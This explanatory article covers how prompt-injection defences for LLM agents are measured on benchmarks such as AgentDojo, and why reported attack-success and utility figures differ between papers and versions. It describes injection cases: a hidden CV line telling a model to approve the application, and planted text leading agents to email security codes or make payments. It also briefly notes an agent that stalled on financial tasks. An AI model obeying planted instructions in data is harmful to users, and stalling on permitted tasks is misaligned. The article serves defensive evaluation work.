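# Why reported scores for prompt-injection defences change, and how to cite them

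## What a prompt-injection score measures

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, uses tools to do things such as read a mailbox, look up a web page, book a room or pay a bill. The model takes a request, then calls tools and reads what they return until it has an answer. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act for the attacker. A defence is anything the operator adds to make such an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful.

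Researchers test defences by giving agents simulated jobs that contain planted instructions, and they report figures such as "the attack succeeded in 2% of cases". These figures often change. This can happen when the authors revise the paper, someone repairs the test or rewrites the software around it, a company updates the model, or somebody tries a better attack. It is hard to understand why the figures change without knowing what they measure.

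### Injections and defences

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the harmless example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve the application. If the model follows that line, it has treated data as an instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. The same trick is more dangerous with an agent, because it can trigger a payment or send out a private file.

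LLMs are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. Databases can keep commands separate from stored data, which finally made an older attack, SQL injection, rare. According to David C, an LLM has no inherent distinction between data and instruction, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and the realistic aim is to reduce its likelihood and impact.

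Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort the existing defences by where they intervene. Filters screen what the agent reads and drop or flag whatever looks like an injection. Prompt-level defences leave the data alone and rearrange the text around it, for instance by marking untrusted passages or repeating the user's request after them. System-level defences restrict what the agent may do, so that it cannot make a harmful call even if the injection persuades the model. (Ma and colleagues also put in this group the training of models to ignore instructions in data, which others might classify differently.)

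Prompt injection remains unsolved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, helped to analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded on every model, but the number of successes differed greatly between models. A defence's score is therefore a rate measured under particular conditions.

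### How AgentDojo runs a test

A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known benchmarks for prompt injection, has four simulated environments. Each has its own tools, user tasks (the legitimate jobs the agent receives) and injection tasks (the attacker's goals). The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair is a security case.

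| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Pairing happens only within an environment, so the total is 629 rather than 97 times 27. That total applies only to the original release. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, counts 949 cases in benchmark version 1.2.1. The original paper is also inconsistent about the number of tools, giving 74 in its text and 70 in the caption of its overview table.

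In one Workspace case, the user task is to say how many appointments the user has on a certain day, and the injection task is to email a security code to the attacker. The harness, meaning the software that runs the agent through the benchmark and scores it, first loads a made-up inbox, calendar and cloud drive. Some fields in this data are placeholders for text that an outsider could plausibly have written. The benchmark also includes, for every user task, a sequence of tool calls that solves it. The harness uses this sequence to place the injection where an agent doing the task properly will come across it. Otherwise many attacks would fail just because the agent never opened the relevant message.

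The agent then gets the user's request and works until it stops. Two functions judge the result, each returning yes or no. The utility function uses the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent did the user's task. The security function checks in a similar way whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Other benchmarks use a second LLM as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well.

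Yes-or-no checks don't record partial success. In one Travel case, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also to email the user's personal details. Against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the attack succeeded in 0% of these cases, but the agent often carried out one of the two parts. The score counts those partial successes as successful defences, even though they can leave the user with an expensive hotel booking.

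### The metrics, and why one of them is not enough

Debenedetti and colleagues report these quantities:

- **Benign utility**: the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack**: the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate**: the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the injection task.

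For GPT-4o without a defence, the 2024 figures were 69.00%, 50.08% and 47.69%. The last of these is 300 cases out of 629.

The first figure, a benign utility of 69.00%, matches 434 out of 629, although benign utility is defined as a share of the 97 user tasks. The same holds for all ten models in the paper's results: every benign-utility value matches a count out of 629, and none matches a count out of 97. The benign runs probably covered the full list of 629 pairs with the injections removed, so each user task was run several times. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a different defence on AgentDojo, describes its own attack-free runs this way. This procedure gives user tasks unequal weight. A Banking task counts nine times and a Slack task five times, so Banking makes up 23% of the score but only 16% of the user tasks. Two papers can therefore both report "benign utility" when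 one averages over user tasks and the other over pairs.

Utility under attack also needs care, because papers describe it differently. Under the original definition, an agent that pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker has failed, since the transfer is a harmful side effect. *SecOPD* describes the metric as success at the user task under injection, and notes that it and attack success are not mutually exclusive. On that reading, the same run counts as both a utility success and an attack success.

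An agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate does not by itself show that an agent resists injection. Command-R+, a weaker model in the 2024 test, carried out the injection task in 6 of 629 cases (0.95%). Judged by that rate alone, it would look like the safest agent in the table, but it was one of the least useful, completing only 25.44% of user tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked on them.

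Defences can produce the same effect on purpose or by accident. The AgentDojo paper tested a classifier that inspects each tool output and aborts the run when it detects an injection. It raised too many false alarms, which cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, according to *The Price of Safety* (2026), which restates the result. Several other defences in the AgentDojo experiment raised benign utility, presumably by putting more emphasis on the user's original request.

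Newer work shows the same trade-off. *CT0* (2026) ran 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks, giving 64 attacked runs per set-up. With no guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when there was no attack. A guard called S1 cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. A second guard, S2, allowed 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. The rule ranks first on attack success, though few people would want to use it. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and conclude that most either give up considerable utility or are insecure.

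An evaluation of a defence needs at least a security figure and a utility figure, measured with the same model on the same tasks, alongside the undefended agent's figures. For example, a defended agent that completes 60% of tasks has lost a lot of utility if the undefended agent completes 90%, but none if the undefended agent also completes 60%.

### A score as the output of a chain

The puzzle of the 97 and the 629 is an example of something general: the number depends on decisions that its name does not reveal. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity question-answering tests, express this as a formula. Leaving out the subscripts that mark the particular benchmark, the score S of a model m is

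S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out, each step working on what the previous one produced.

**D is the data**, meaning the tasks and what counts as a right answer. In AgentDojo this includes the made-up mailboxes and bank accounts. The choice of tasks can favour one type of defence. In the 2024 paper, a simple tool filter lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter has the agent select the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. It did well because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to write or send something. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter could not block it by removing tools. The same filter would score worse on a benchmark with more such cases.

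**P is the prompt specification**, meaning how the task reaches the model through the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the format of the tools' output. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) changed the names of tools in AgentDojo. Renaming a tool that the attack did not need changed the attack success rate by 0.88 percentage points, with an interval from −1.00 to +2.76, which is compatible with no effect. Benign utility varied more. The agent called the tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs with either wording, so it had not simply avoided the renamed tool.

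Standing instructions can matter much more than names. In *Render Before Reading*, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default prompt. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left details open, so part of its apparent security was hesitation. They therefore added an instruction saying that the agent had enough information to act.

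**I is inference**, or how the model is run: its settings, how much text it can take in and produce, and how many steps it can take. *CT0* stopped its agents after twelve steps. *SecOPD* allowed its defended model a context (the text a model can take in at once) of up to 32,768 tokens, or word fragments, and the undefended model 16,384. This may have made no difference, but a longer context could by itself help an agent finish long tasks, and the comparison would then count that gain as an effect of the defence.

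**E is extraction and scoring**, the step that turns what the agent did into a verdict. AgentDojo does this by checking the final state. Scoring conventions differ; for example, the documentation for a version of the benchmark on a UK government code site, also titled *AgentDojo*, lists "security", meaning that the agent avoided the attack. An attack success rate of 2% would appear there as 98%, and copying that figure as an attack success rate could make a strong defence look very weak.

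**A is aggregation**, the rule that combines the verdicts into one number, usually a plain average over cases. AgentDojo also supports a stricter rule that counts a case as compromised if any of several attacks succeeds. In the 2024 experiments, this rule raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o by about ten points with no change to the model.

Berriche and colleagues wrote the formula for tests without an attacker. For a defended agent it needs more inputs, and one way to write them in is

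S = A(E(Iₜ(m, d, P(D, a))))

Here a is the attack, d the code of the defence, and t the date of the run.

The attack fills placeholders in the test data, so a score depends on both. The attack's wording alone can change the score a lot. In the 2024 paper, three ways of phrasing the injection each succeeded against GPT-4o in less than 6% of cases, and a fourth succeeded in about half. A citation of an AgentDojo score is therefore incomplete unless it names the attack. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo* (2024) stresses that the suite has no fixed injections built into it, because attacks improve. Ma and colleagues call AgentDojo static, since most papers run it with the hand-written attacks it ships with. Both descriptions are fair, because the first is about how the suite is designed and the second is about how it is usually run.

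A static attack is fixed in advance and used unchanged against every defence, so a is a constant in the formula. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the model or defence under test, so a depends on m, d and how much effort the attacker spent. Adaptive attacks are the right way to test security, but they make scores harder to compare because two defences have usually not faced the same attack.

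The defence has its own letter because a paper's description of a method is not the program that ran. Changing a detection threshold, or the rule for what happens after an alarm, can change both security and utility. The date matters because many papers test models hosted by a provider, which can change or withdraw them. A name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different models over time. A model snapshot is a dated, fixed release, and the sample code in the AgentDojo paper specifies one from May 2024. Berriche and colleagues ask anyone testing closed models to report the exact model identifier and the time of the run.

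If only E or A changes, a researcher who kept the raw outputs can rescore them, and any difference in the result comes from the new rule alone. If something further upstream changes, the agent has to run again, and its behaviour will vary for other reasons as well. Changing any of the three additions (attack, defence or date) therefore requires a new run.

### What it means to get the same result again

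People often ask whether a result "reproduces" or "replicates", but the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that disciplines use these words in different and sometimes contradictory ways. It defined *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data and code, *replicability* as getting consistent results from studies that each gather their own data, and *generalizability* as results holding in other contexts. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped its definitions of the first two terms, so that "reproduced" now means that another team got the result with the original team's materials, and "replicated" means that another team got it with materials developed independently. ACM did not change the older badges.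 When discussing a defence's score, it is safer to ask the full question, such as whether another team got the same score with the same data and code.

*Does the same set-up give the same number again?* Here every term in the formula is unchanged, and only time has passed. Recalculating a score from stored outputs should give almost exactly the same number. Debenedetti and colleagues released all their models' outputs, with a notebook that rebuilds the figures and tables, so anyone can check the arithmetic even after a provider has withdrawn the models. New runs may give a different number, because, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out, an agent given exactly the same task twice may produce different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this on 60,000 runs of six agent systems and found that scores from single runs varied over ranges of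 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Those scores measured general task success, not security, but readers should still be cautious about a claim that one defence beats another by two points on one run each.

In an independent re-implementation, someone else writes the harness or the defence from the published description and keeps the intended tasks, model and attack. Getting the same score suggests that the description contains everything that matters. A different score is harder to interpret, because the new team may have made a mistake, the original authors may have made one, or the paper may have left open a choice that the two teams made differently. Rerunning the original code cannot reveal an error in that code, because the rerun repeats the error.

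*Does the conclusion survive a new model or a new attack?* Here somebody changes m or a on purpose. The number will almost certainly change, and it would be odd to call that a failure to reproduce. The question is whether the claim based on the number still holds, for example that a filter protects agents or that one defence is better than another. A filter can score 0% in every rerun and in a second team's code, yet still fail against an attacker who words the injection differently. Ma and colleagues found that static tests often overestimate defences in this way.

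*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which automatically evaluates studies of the inner workings of AI models, makes a similar distinction. It first has a fresh session try to obtain the reported results without seeing the original report. It then checks separately whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task.

The National Academies suggest that replication is often better expressed as a degree than as a yes or no, and this suits defences well. Suppose a re-run doubles an attack success rate from 2% to 4%. Whether this matters depends on the claim. The defence is still far better than none if attacks on the undefended agent succeed half the time, but it may no longer be better than a rival at 3%.

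## What statistics alone can change: chance, repeated attempts and the mix of tasks

Attack success can rise from 2% to 4% even when the agent, the defence and the wording of the attack stay the same. The difference may depend on how many cases each test used, how much those cases have in common, how many tries the attacker had, and whether both tests used the same tasks.

### The margin around a single score

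Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a sample. Its tasks stand for a much larger set that someone could have written, and the score estimates how the model would do on all of them. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the true value. For yes-or-no verdicts it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of cases. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score will contain the true value in about 95% of samples.

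The 2024 attack on undefended GPT-4o succeeded in 300 of 629 cases, or 47.7%. The standard error is √(0.477 × 0.523/629) = 0.0199, or about 2.0 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.9 points, so the interval runs from 43.8% to 51.6%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. Smaller tests have wider margins. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, ran its adaptive attacks on 80 AgentDojo pairs, and at that size a rate near 50% has a margin of 11 points.

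The formula works badly for low rates, which are usually the ones reported for defences. In the *CT0* experiment, 2 of 64 attacks, or 3.1%, got past the guard S2. The formula gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the interval would extend below zero. The Wilson interval, an alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 0.9% to 10.7%.

The standard error combines two kinds of chance, which Miller separates:

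Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

Here x is the probability of success on a given case, and Var(x) measures how much that probability differs between cases. E[σ²] is the average variance of a single outcome around its own probability, which is due to chance. When someone repeats the same benchmark, only this chance variation changes the score, because the tasks are the same.

In Miller's worked example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and luck makes up two thirds of the variance. With 629 such cases, a single run's score would fall within 3.2 points of the agent's long-run average on those tasks 95% of the time. Averaging two runs would cut the total variance by a third, and averaging four would cut it by half. More runs could never cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more tasks.

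### Cases that share tasks

All this assumes that the cases are independent, but AgentDojo's are not. The original 629 cases share only 27 injection tasks, and each Workspace injection task appears in 40 of them. An agent that refuses to email a security code in one case will probably refuse in most of the other 39, so the 40 cases provide much less information than 40 unrelated tests. Attack success varied a great deal between goals and environments in 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, while the Travel task with the Paris hotel never succeeded.

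The usual correction is a clustered standard error. It puts related cases in groups and adds a term for every pair of cases within a group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(plain) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Each s is the result of one case, 1 or 0, and s̄ is the average over all cases. The sum covers all pairs of different cases in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If cases in a group tend to have the same result, the products of their differences from s̄ are mostly positive and the error grows. If the cases are unrelated, the products cancel and the plain formula is correct. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation.

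This matters more on some benchmarks than on others. For Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the plain one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

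A weak correlation of 0.1 between cases with the same injection task would widen the GPT-4o score's margin of error from 3.9 to 7.4 points. If such cases always agreed, the margin would be about 20 points. Calculating the actual margin requires the case-by-case results, which Debenedetti and colleagues released.

Every AgentDojo case belongs to two groups, one for its user task and one for its injection task. To account for both, an analyst can add the variance clustered by user task to the variance clustered by injection task, then subtract the plain variance, which the sum counts twice. The result is only approximate with 27 injection tasks, because clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups.

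### Comparing two defences

When two papers report scores with standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(SE²(A) + SE²(B)). On 629 cases, scores of 2% and 4% are roughly 13 and 25 successes. The difference is 1.9 points, and its 95% margin of error is also 1.9 points, so the doubling is at the limit of what chance could plausibly produce, even before any correction for clustering. On 80 cases, chance could easily produce the same doubling.

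If both defences faced the same cases, a paired comparison is better. It calculates the difference between their results on each case, then the standard error of those differences. The difference is zero when both defences held or both failed, so the result depends on the cases where only one held.

Suppose attacks beat defence A in 63 of 629 cases and defence B in 44. The difference is 3.0 points and the unpaired margin of error is 3.1 points, so B's lead could be chance. Now suppose the records show that both defences failed in the same 40 cases, so only A failed in 23 and only B failed in 4. The paired margin is 1.6 points, and the lead looks real. Pairing gives a more precise comparison from the same scores, but it requires knowing which cases failed, so readers can't do it if a paper publishes only percentages. Pairing does not remove clustering, but Miller gives a version of the formula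 that handles both.

Four attacks succeeded against S1 and two against S2, the two *CT0* guards, but this difference is too small to rank them reliably. Even if both attacks that beat S2 also beat S1, the ranking would depend on the two attacks that beat only S1. If the guards were equally good, two such cases would both favour the same guard half the time.

A test can also be too small to detect a real difference. Miller gives an example that assumes evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' success probabilities. Running 629 independent cases once each would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.4 points. With 80 cases, the difference would have to be about 21 points for the same chance of detection. Scores near zero vary less, so smaller differences are detectable there, but finding "no significant difference" on 80 cases is still weak evidence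 that two defences are equally good.

Leaderboards make many comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten defences make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two pairs would still appear to differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which models were better were justified only after pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons.

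*evalci* (2026) presents a software library for these calculations and describes every routine in it as decades old, yet most published evaluations still lack error bars.

### A reported zero

When no attack succeeds, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to calculate how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

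A result of 0 successful attacks out of 629 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.48%. At that rate, an agent that encountered 10,000 injections would carry out about 48 of them. The pattern-matching rule in *CT0* stopped all 64 attacks, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.6%.

Clustering weakens these limits too. In the extreme case where every injection task either always works or never does, AgentDojo's 629 cases amount to 27 observations, and a result of no successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 10%. The limits also apply only to the attack that the researchers ran.

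### How much scores vary between runs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, measured how much a security score varies when the same test is repeated. Their benchmark runs agents with working tools in isolated containers, and an LLM judges the outcome. They ran it four times on two models, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and report the standard deviation of the unsafe outcome rate for each kind of attack. This rate is the share of tasks that the judge scored 0.5 or less for outcome safety. It is close to an attack success rate, though the judge can also give partial credit.

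The standard deviations ranged from 2.3 to 9.8 points across five kinds of test. For prompt injections in content with no other task material around them, they were 3.5 points for GLM-5 and 2.3 for MiniMax-M2.5. Chance alone would produce deviations of about this size. The benchmark has 181 indirect-injection tasks, and a rate of 25% on that many independent tasks would have a standard error of 3.2 points.

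Li and colleagues consider the variation small compared with the differences between models, which is fair when one model scores 1% and another 38%. But a defence's effect can be small enough for the variation to matter. On this same kind of injection, the Shield defence lowered the unsafe outcome rate by 7.2 points on both models, from 23.2% to 16.0% on GLM-5 and from 38.1% to 30.9% on MiniMax-M2.5. If defended runs vary as much as undefended ones, two single runs could differ by chance alone by 9.7 points on GLM-5 and 6.4 on MiniMax-M2.5. The improvement is therefore within the noise for GLM-5 and just outside it for MiniMax-M2.5. Even this comparison is uncertain, because four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

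A ± sign after a score can refer to variation between runs or to the margin of error from having a limited number of test cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports utility under attack on AgentDojo as 65.08 ± 0.55 in Slack and 50.00 ± 6.81 in Travel, for an undefended GPT-4o agent. These figures are consistent with three runs in each environment, with the ± value giving the standard deviation between runs. The Slack result barely changed between runs, but Slack has only 105 cases, which gives a margin of about 9 points for a rate of 65%. A reader who mistook ± 0.55 for that margin would think the result far more precise than it is.

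*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores kept varying even at temperature 0, where the same input should give the same output. A language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and the software normally picks one at random. Temperature controls how random the pick is, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable fragment.

One reason a model often gives different outputs for the same input is that computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such operations for each fragment of text it writes, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The discrepancy is tiny and matters only when two fragments are almost equally likely to come next. But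 an agent may write thousands of fragments in one task, and once one differs, the model continues from a different text. It may then open another file or word a tool call differently.

Even if temperature 0 did remove the randomness, it would be a poor way to get a steadier score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for that purpose, because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average. For example, a simplified agent might decide with a single word whether to obey an injection, and obey with probability 30% in every case. At temperature 0 it would always pick the more likely word, which is to refuse, so its measured attack success rate would be 0%. In use at a normal temperature, the same agent would obey about 30% of injections.

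An easy check is to run the undefended agent twice and compare the scores. If they differ by three points, a three-point gain from a defence is little evidence that the defence works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference between them.

### Repeated attempts

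Running a test several times and averaging the results makes the score steadier without pushing it up or down. Counting a case as compromised if *any* of several attempts succeeds does push it up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 2%, this gives 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 40% for 25.

CAISI tested the effect on agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in work it published in January 2025. It used five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. With one attempt, the average success rate was 57%. CAISI then made each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%. (The same work reports a rise from 11% to 81% with newly built attacks, which is a change of attack and not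 of counting.)

The formula predicts a much larger rise. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attack would fail all 25 times in fewer than one case in a billion, and the success rate would be practically 100%. So the cases cannot all have had the same chance. CAISI did find large differences between the five tasks, some well above the 57% average and others well below it. But even with a 20% chance per attempt, an attack would succeed within 25 attempts more than 99% of the time. For the rate to end at 80%, a substantial share of the cases must have had a chance close to zero on each attempt.

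In one mixture that fits, attacks never succeed on a fifth of the cases, and each attempt on the others has a 71% chance of success. Many other mixtures fit just as well. A case that survived 25 attempts is not necessarily safe, since by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 11%.

A single-attempt score is ambiguous. Suppose two defences both have a reported attack success rate of 2%. Under the first, every case has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, so an attacker who can send 25 emails will succeed in about 40% of cases. Under the second, 2% of cases always fail and the others never do, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker. Telling the two defences apart requires testing each case more than once. The realistic number of attempts depends on the setting. An attacker can easily send another email, but may get only one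 chance to alter a particular document.

The extra attempts can also come from different wordings. *Render Before Reading* tried seven attack templates on each of 130 AgentDojo pairs, for 910 trials, and counted a pair as compromised if at least one template worked. If each template succeeded on 5% of pairs, the reported rate would be 5% if all seven worked on the same pairs, about 30% if their successes were independent, and 35% if no two worked on the same pair. Comparing this rate with a single-template score from another paper can make the defence look worse than it is.

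### The mix of tasks

An overall score is an average, so it changes when the proportions of easy and hard cases change. AgentDojo's original total is

629 = 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9

for Workspace, Slack, Travel and Banking. *SecOPD* lists 560 Workspace cases in benchmark version 1.2.1 and the old numbers for the other three environments. With 40 user tasks, 560 cases means 14 injection tasks instead of 6, and the total becomes 949. Workspace has grown from 38% of the benchmark to 59%.

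The table illustrates the effect by applying made-up attack success rates to the sets of cases that different papers have used. The rates are 20% for Workspace cases, 90% for Slack, 30% for Travel and 60% for Banking.

| Set of cases | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Banking | Total | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 240 | 105 | 140 | 144 | 629 | 43.1% |
| Version 1.2.1 | 560 | 105 | 140 | 144 | 949 | 35.3% |
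| Ma and colleagues | 0 | 105 | 140 | 144 | 389 | 57.3% |
| *SecPO*, adaptive attacks | 48 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 80 | 39.0% |

The overall rate falls by almost eight points between the first two rows, although the attack succeeds just as often as before in every environment. Someone comparing a 2024 score with a recent one could easily credit that fall to a better model or defence. In practice, the eight new injection tasks may also be easier or harder than the old six, which would change the Workspace rate.

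Ma and colleagues left out Workspace because, in 52.9% of its cases in their preliminary test, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Their method uses an attack's results to improve it, and such cases would have used up the budget while providing little useful information. The choice is sensible, but it removes the environment that dominates the current benchmark. *SecPO* used all four environments for its static attacks and 80 pairs from three of them for its adaptive attacks, so the gap between its static and adaptive scores reflects a change in the mix of tasks as well as the change of attack.

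Weighting can also change a score when the cases are identical. The overall figures in *Indirect Prompt Injections* equal the plain average of the four environments, so Slack's 105 cases count as much as Workspace's 560. For the undefended GPT-4o agent, this gives a utility under attack of 60.9%, whereas weighting by cases would give 56.1%. Repeating the user's request after each tool call, a simple prompt-level defence, raises the plain average to 69.9% and the case-weighted average to 73.1%. The defence therefore adds 9 points to the plain average and 17 to the case-weighted one. The gap is mostly due to how much the defence helped in Workspace.

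Missing results can also change the mix of tasks. A Stanford page that collects results on the benchmark of Debenedetti and colleagues covers 1,081 items and 29 models or defended models, but has results for only 74% of the combinations. The page ranks models by their average score, so two models next to each other in the ranking may have been tested on different items.

Publishing the rate and the number of cases for each environment solves this problem. A reader can then apply the old weights to the new results, or the new weights to the old ones, and see how much of the difference remains. With the illustrative rates above, applying the 2024 weights to the newer result would change 35.3% to 43.1%, leaving no difference.

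## Comparing versions of the same paper

Two people can cite the same table in the same paper and give different numbers if the authors revised the paper after the first person read it. The first and current versions of AgentDojo, for example, differ in most of their results.

### How a preprint changes

Researchers in this field usually post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, before it is peer-reviewed. Such a paper is called a preprint. Authors can change a preprint by uploading a replacement, and arXiv labels the versions v1, v2 and so on. The older versions stay online, each at its own address, and the paper's page lists their dates. Authors can add a comment saying what they changed, but many don't.

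An arXiv address without a version number leads to the newest version, so a citation written in the summer of 2024 may now lead to tables from that November. Other websites that copy or convert arXiv papers may instead show an older version.

Many preprints later become conference papers. Referees comment on the submission, the authors revise it, and the organisers publish the final version in the conference proceedings. Authors often update the preprint at about the same time, but nobody checks that the two texts match, and the authors can keep changing the preprint after the proceedings are out. A number in the preprint may therefore be different or missing in the proceedings.

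The AgentDojo paper first appeared in June 2024, and its current arXiv text dates from November. Debenedetti and colleagues also published it in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The June subtitle was "A Dynamic Environment to Evaluate Attacks and Defenses for LLM Agents", but the conference listing has "Prompt Injection Attacks" instead of "Attacks". The software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still offers a citation with the June title and an arXiv number that doesn't specify a version. Because that number leads to the current text, anyone who copies the citation gives the June title but directs readers to the November figures.

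### The results for each model

Both versions describe a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. The table below gives results for undefended agents, in per cent, with the June figure first. A single number means the figure did not change.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.39 → 66.61 | 49.60 → 52.46 | 12.89 → 11.29 |
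| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.10 | 30.05 → 33.23 | 30.52 → 26.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | new: 78.22 | new: 51.19 | new: 33.86 |
| Command-R+ | 27.78 → 25.44 | 25.60 → 25.12 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.09 | 34.02 → 34.18 | 13.35 → 12.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.29 → 45.63 | 29.61 → 28.93 | 27.50 → 25.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.98 → 33.86 | 34.82 → 34.66 | 8.90 → 8.43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.98 → 63.43 | 51.67 → 54.05 | 31.96 → 28.62 |
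| GPT-4o | 69.00 | 44.99 → 50.08 | 53.10 → 47.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.16 → 34.50 | 19.39 → 18.28 | 15.10 → 20.03 |

(The June table says only "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet". These are presumably the Claude 3 models that the later table names.)

For the nine models in both versions, 23 of the 27 figures changed, most of them by less than four points. The largest change was in the attack success rate against GPT-4o, the figure later papers are most likely to use as a baseline. The number of successful attacks fell from 334 to 300.

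The ranking of models by how easy they are to attack changed less between versions than the percentages did. The nine models in both versions have the same order by attack success, from GPT-4o (highest) to Command-R+ (lowest). By benign utility, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 swapped places. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is new in the current version, ranks first on benign utility, so the June table's result that GPT-4o completes the most tasks no longer holds.

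### A conclusion that shrank

One experiment in the paper tests whether knowing the names of the user and the model helps the attacker. A generic attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases in both versions of the paper. With both names correct, the success rate was 53.1% in the June version and is 47.7% in the current one, so the gain from knowing the names fell from 7.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

That is a fall from 46 extra successes to 12. If the two rates came from unrelated samples, the 95% margin on their difference would be about 5.5 points. The June gain was outside that margin, and the current one is well inside it. A paired comparison might narrow the margin. In the current table, the user's name alone adds 0.3 points, and the model's name alone subtracts 1.0. These figures are what one would expect if correct names made little or no difference.

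Wrong names have a much larger effect. In the current version, the attack's success rate falls to 23.2% when it addresses the wrong user and to 23.7% when it names the wrong model. It is therefore still fair to cite the paper for the claim that a bad guess weakens this attack, but the paper now provides very little support for the claim that a good guess strengthens it.

### The results for each defence, and a probable misprint

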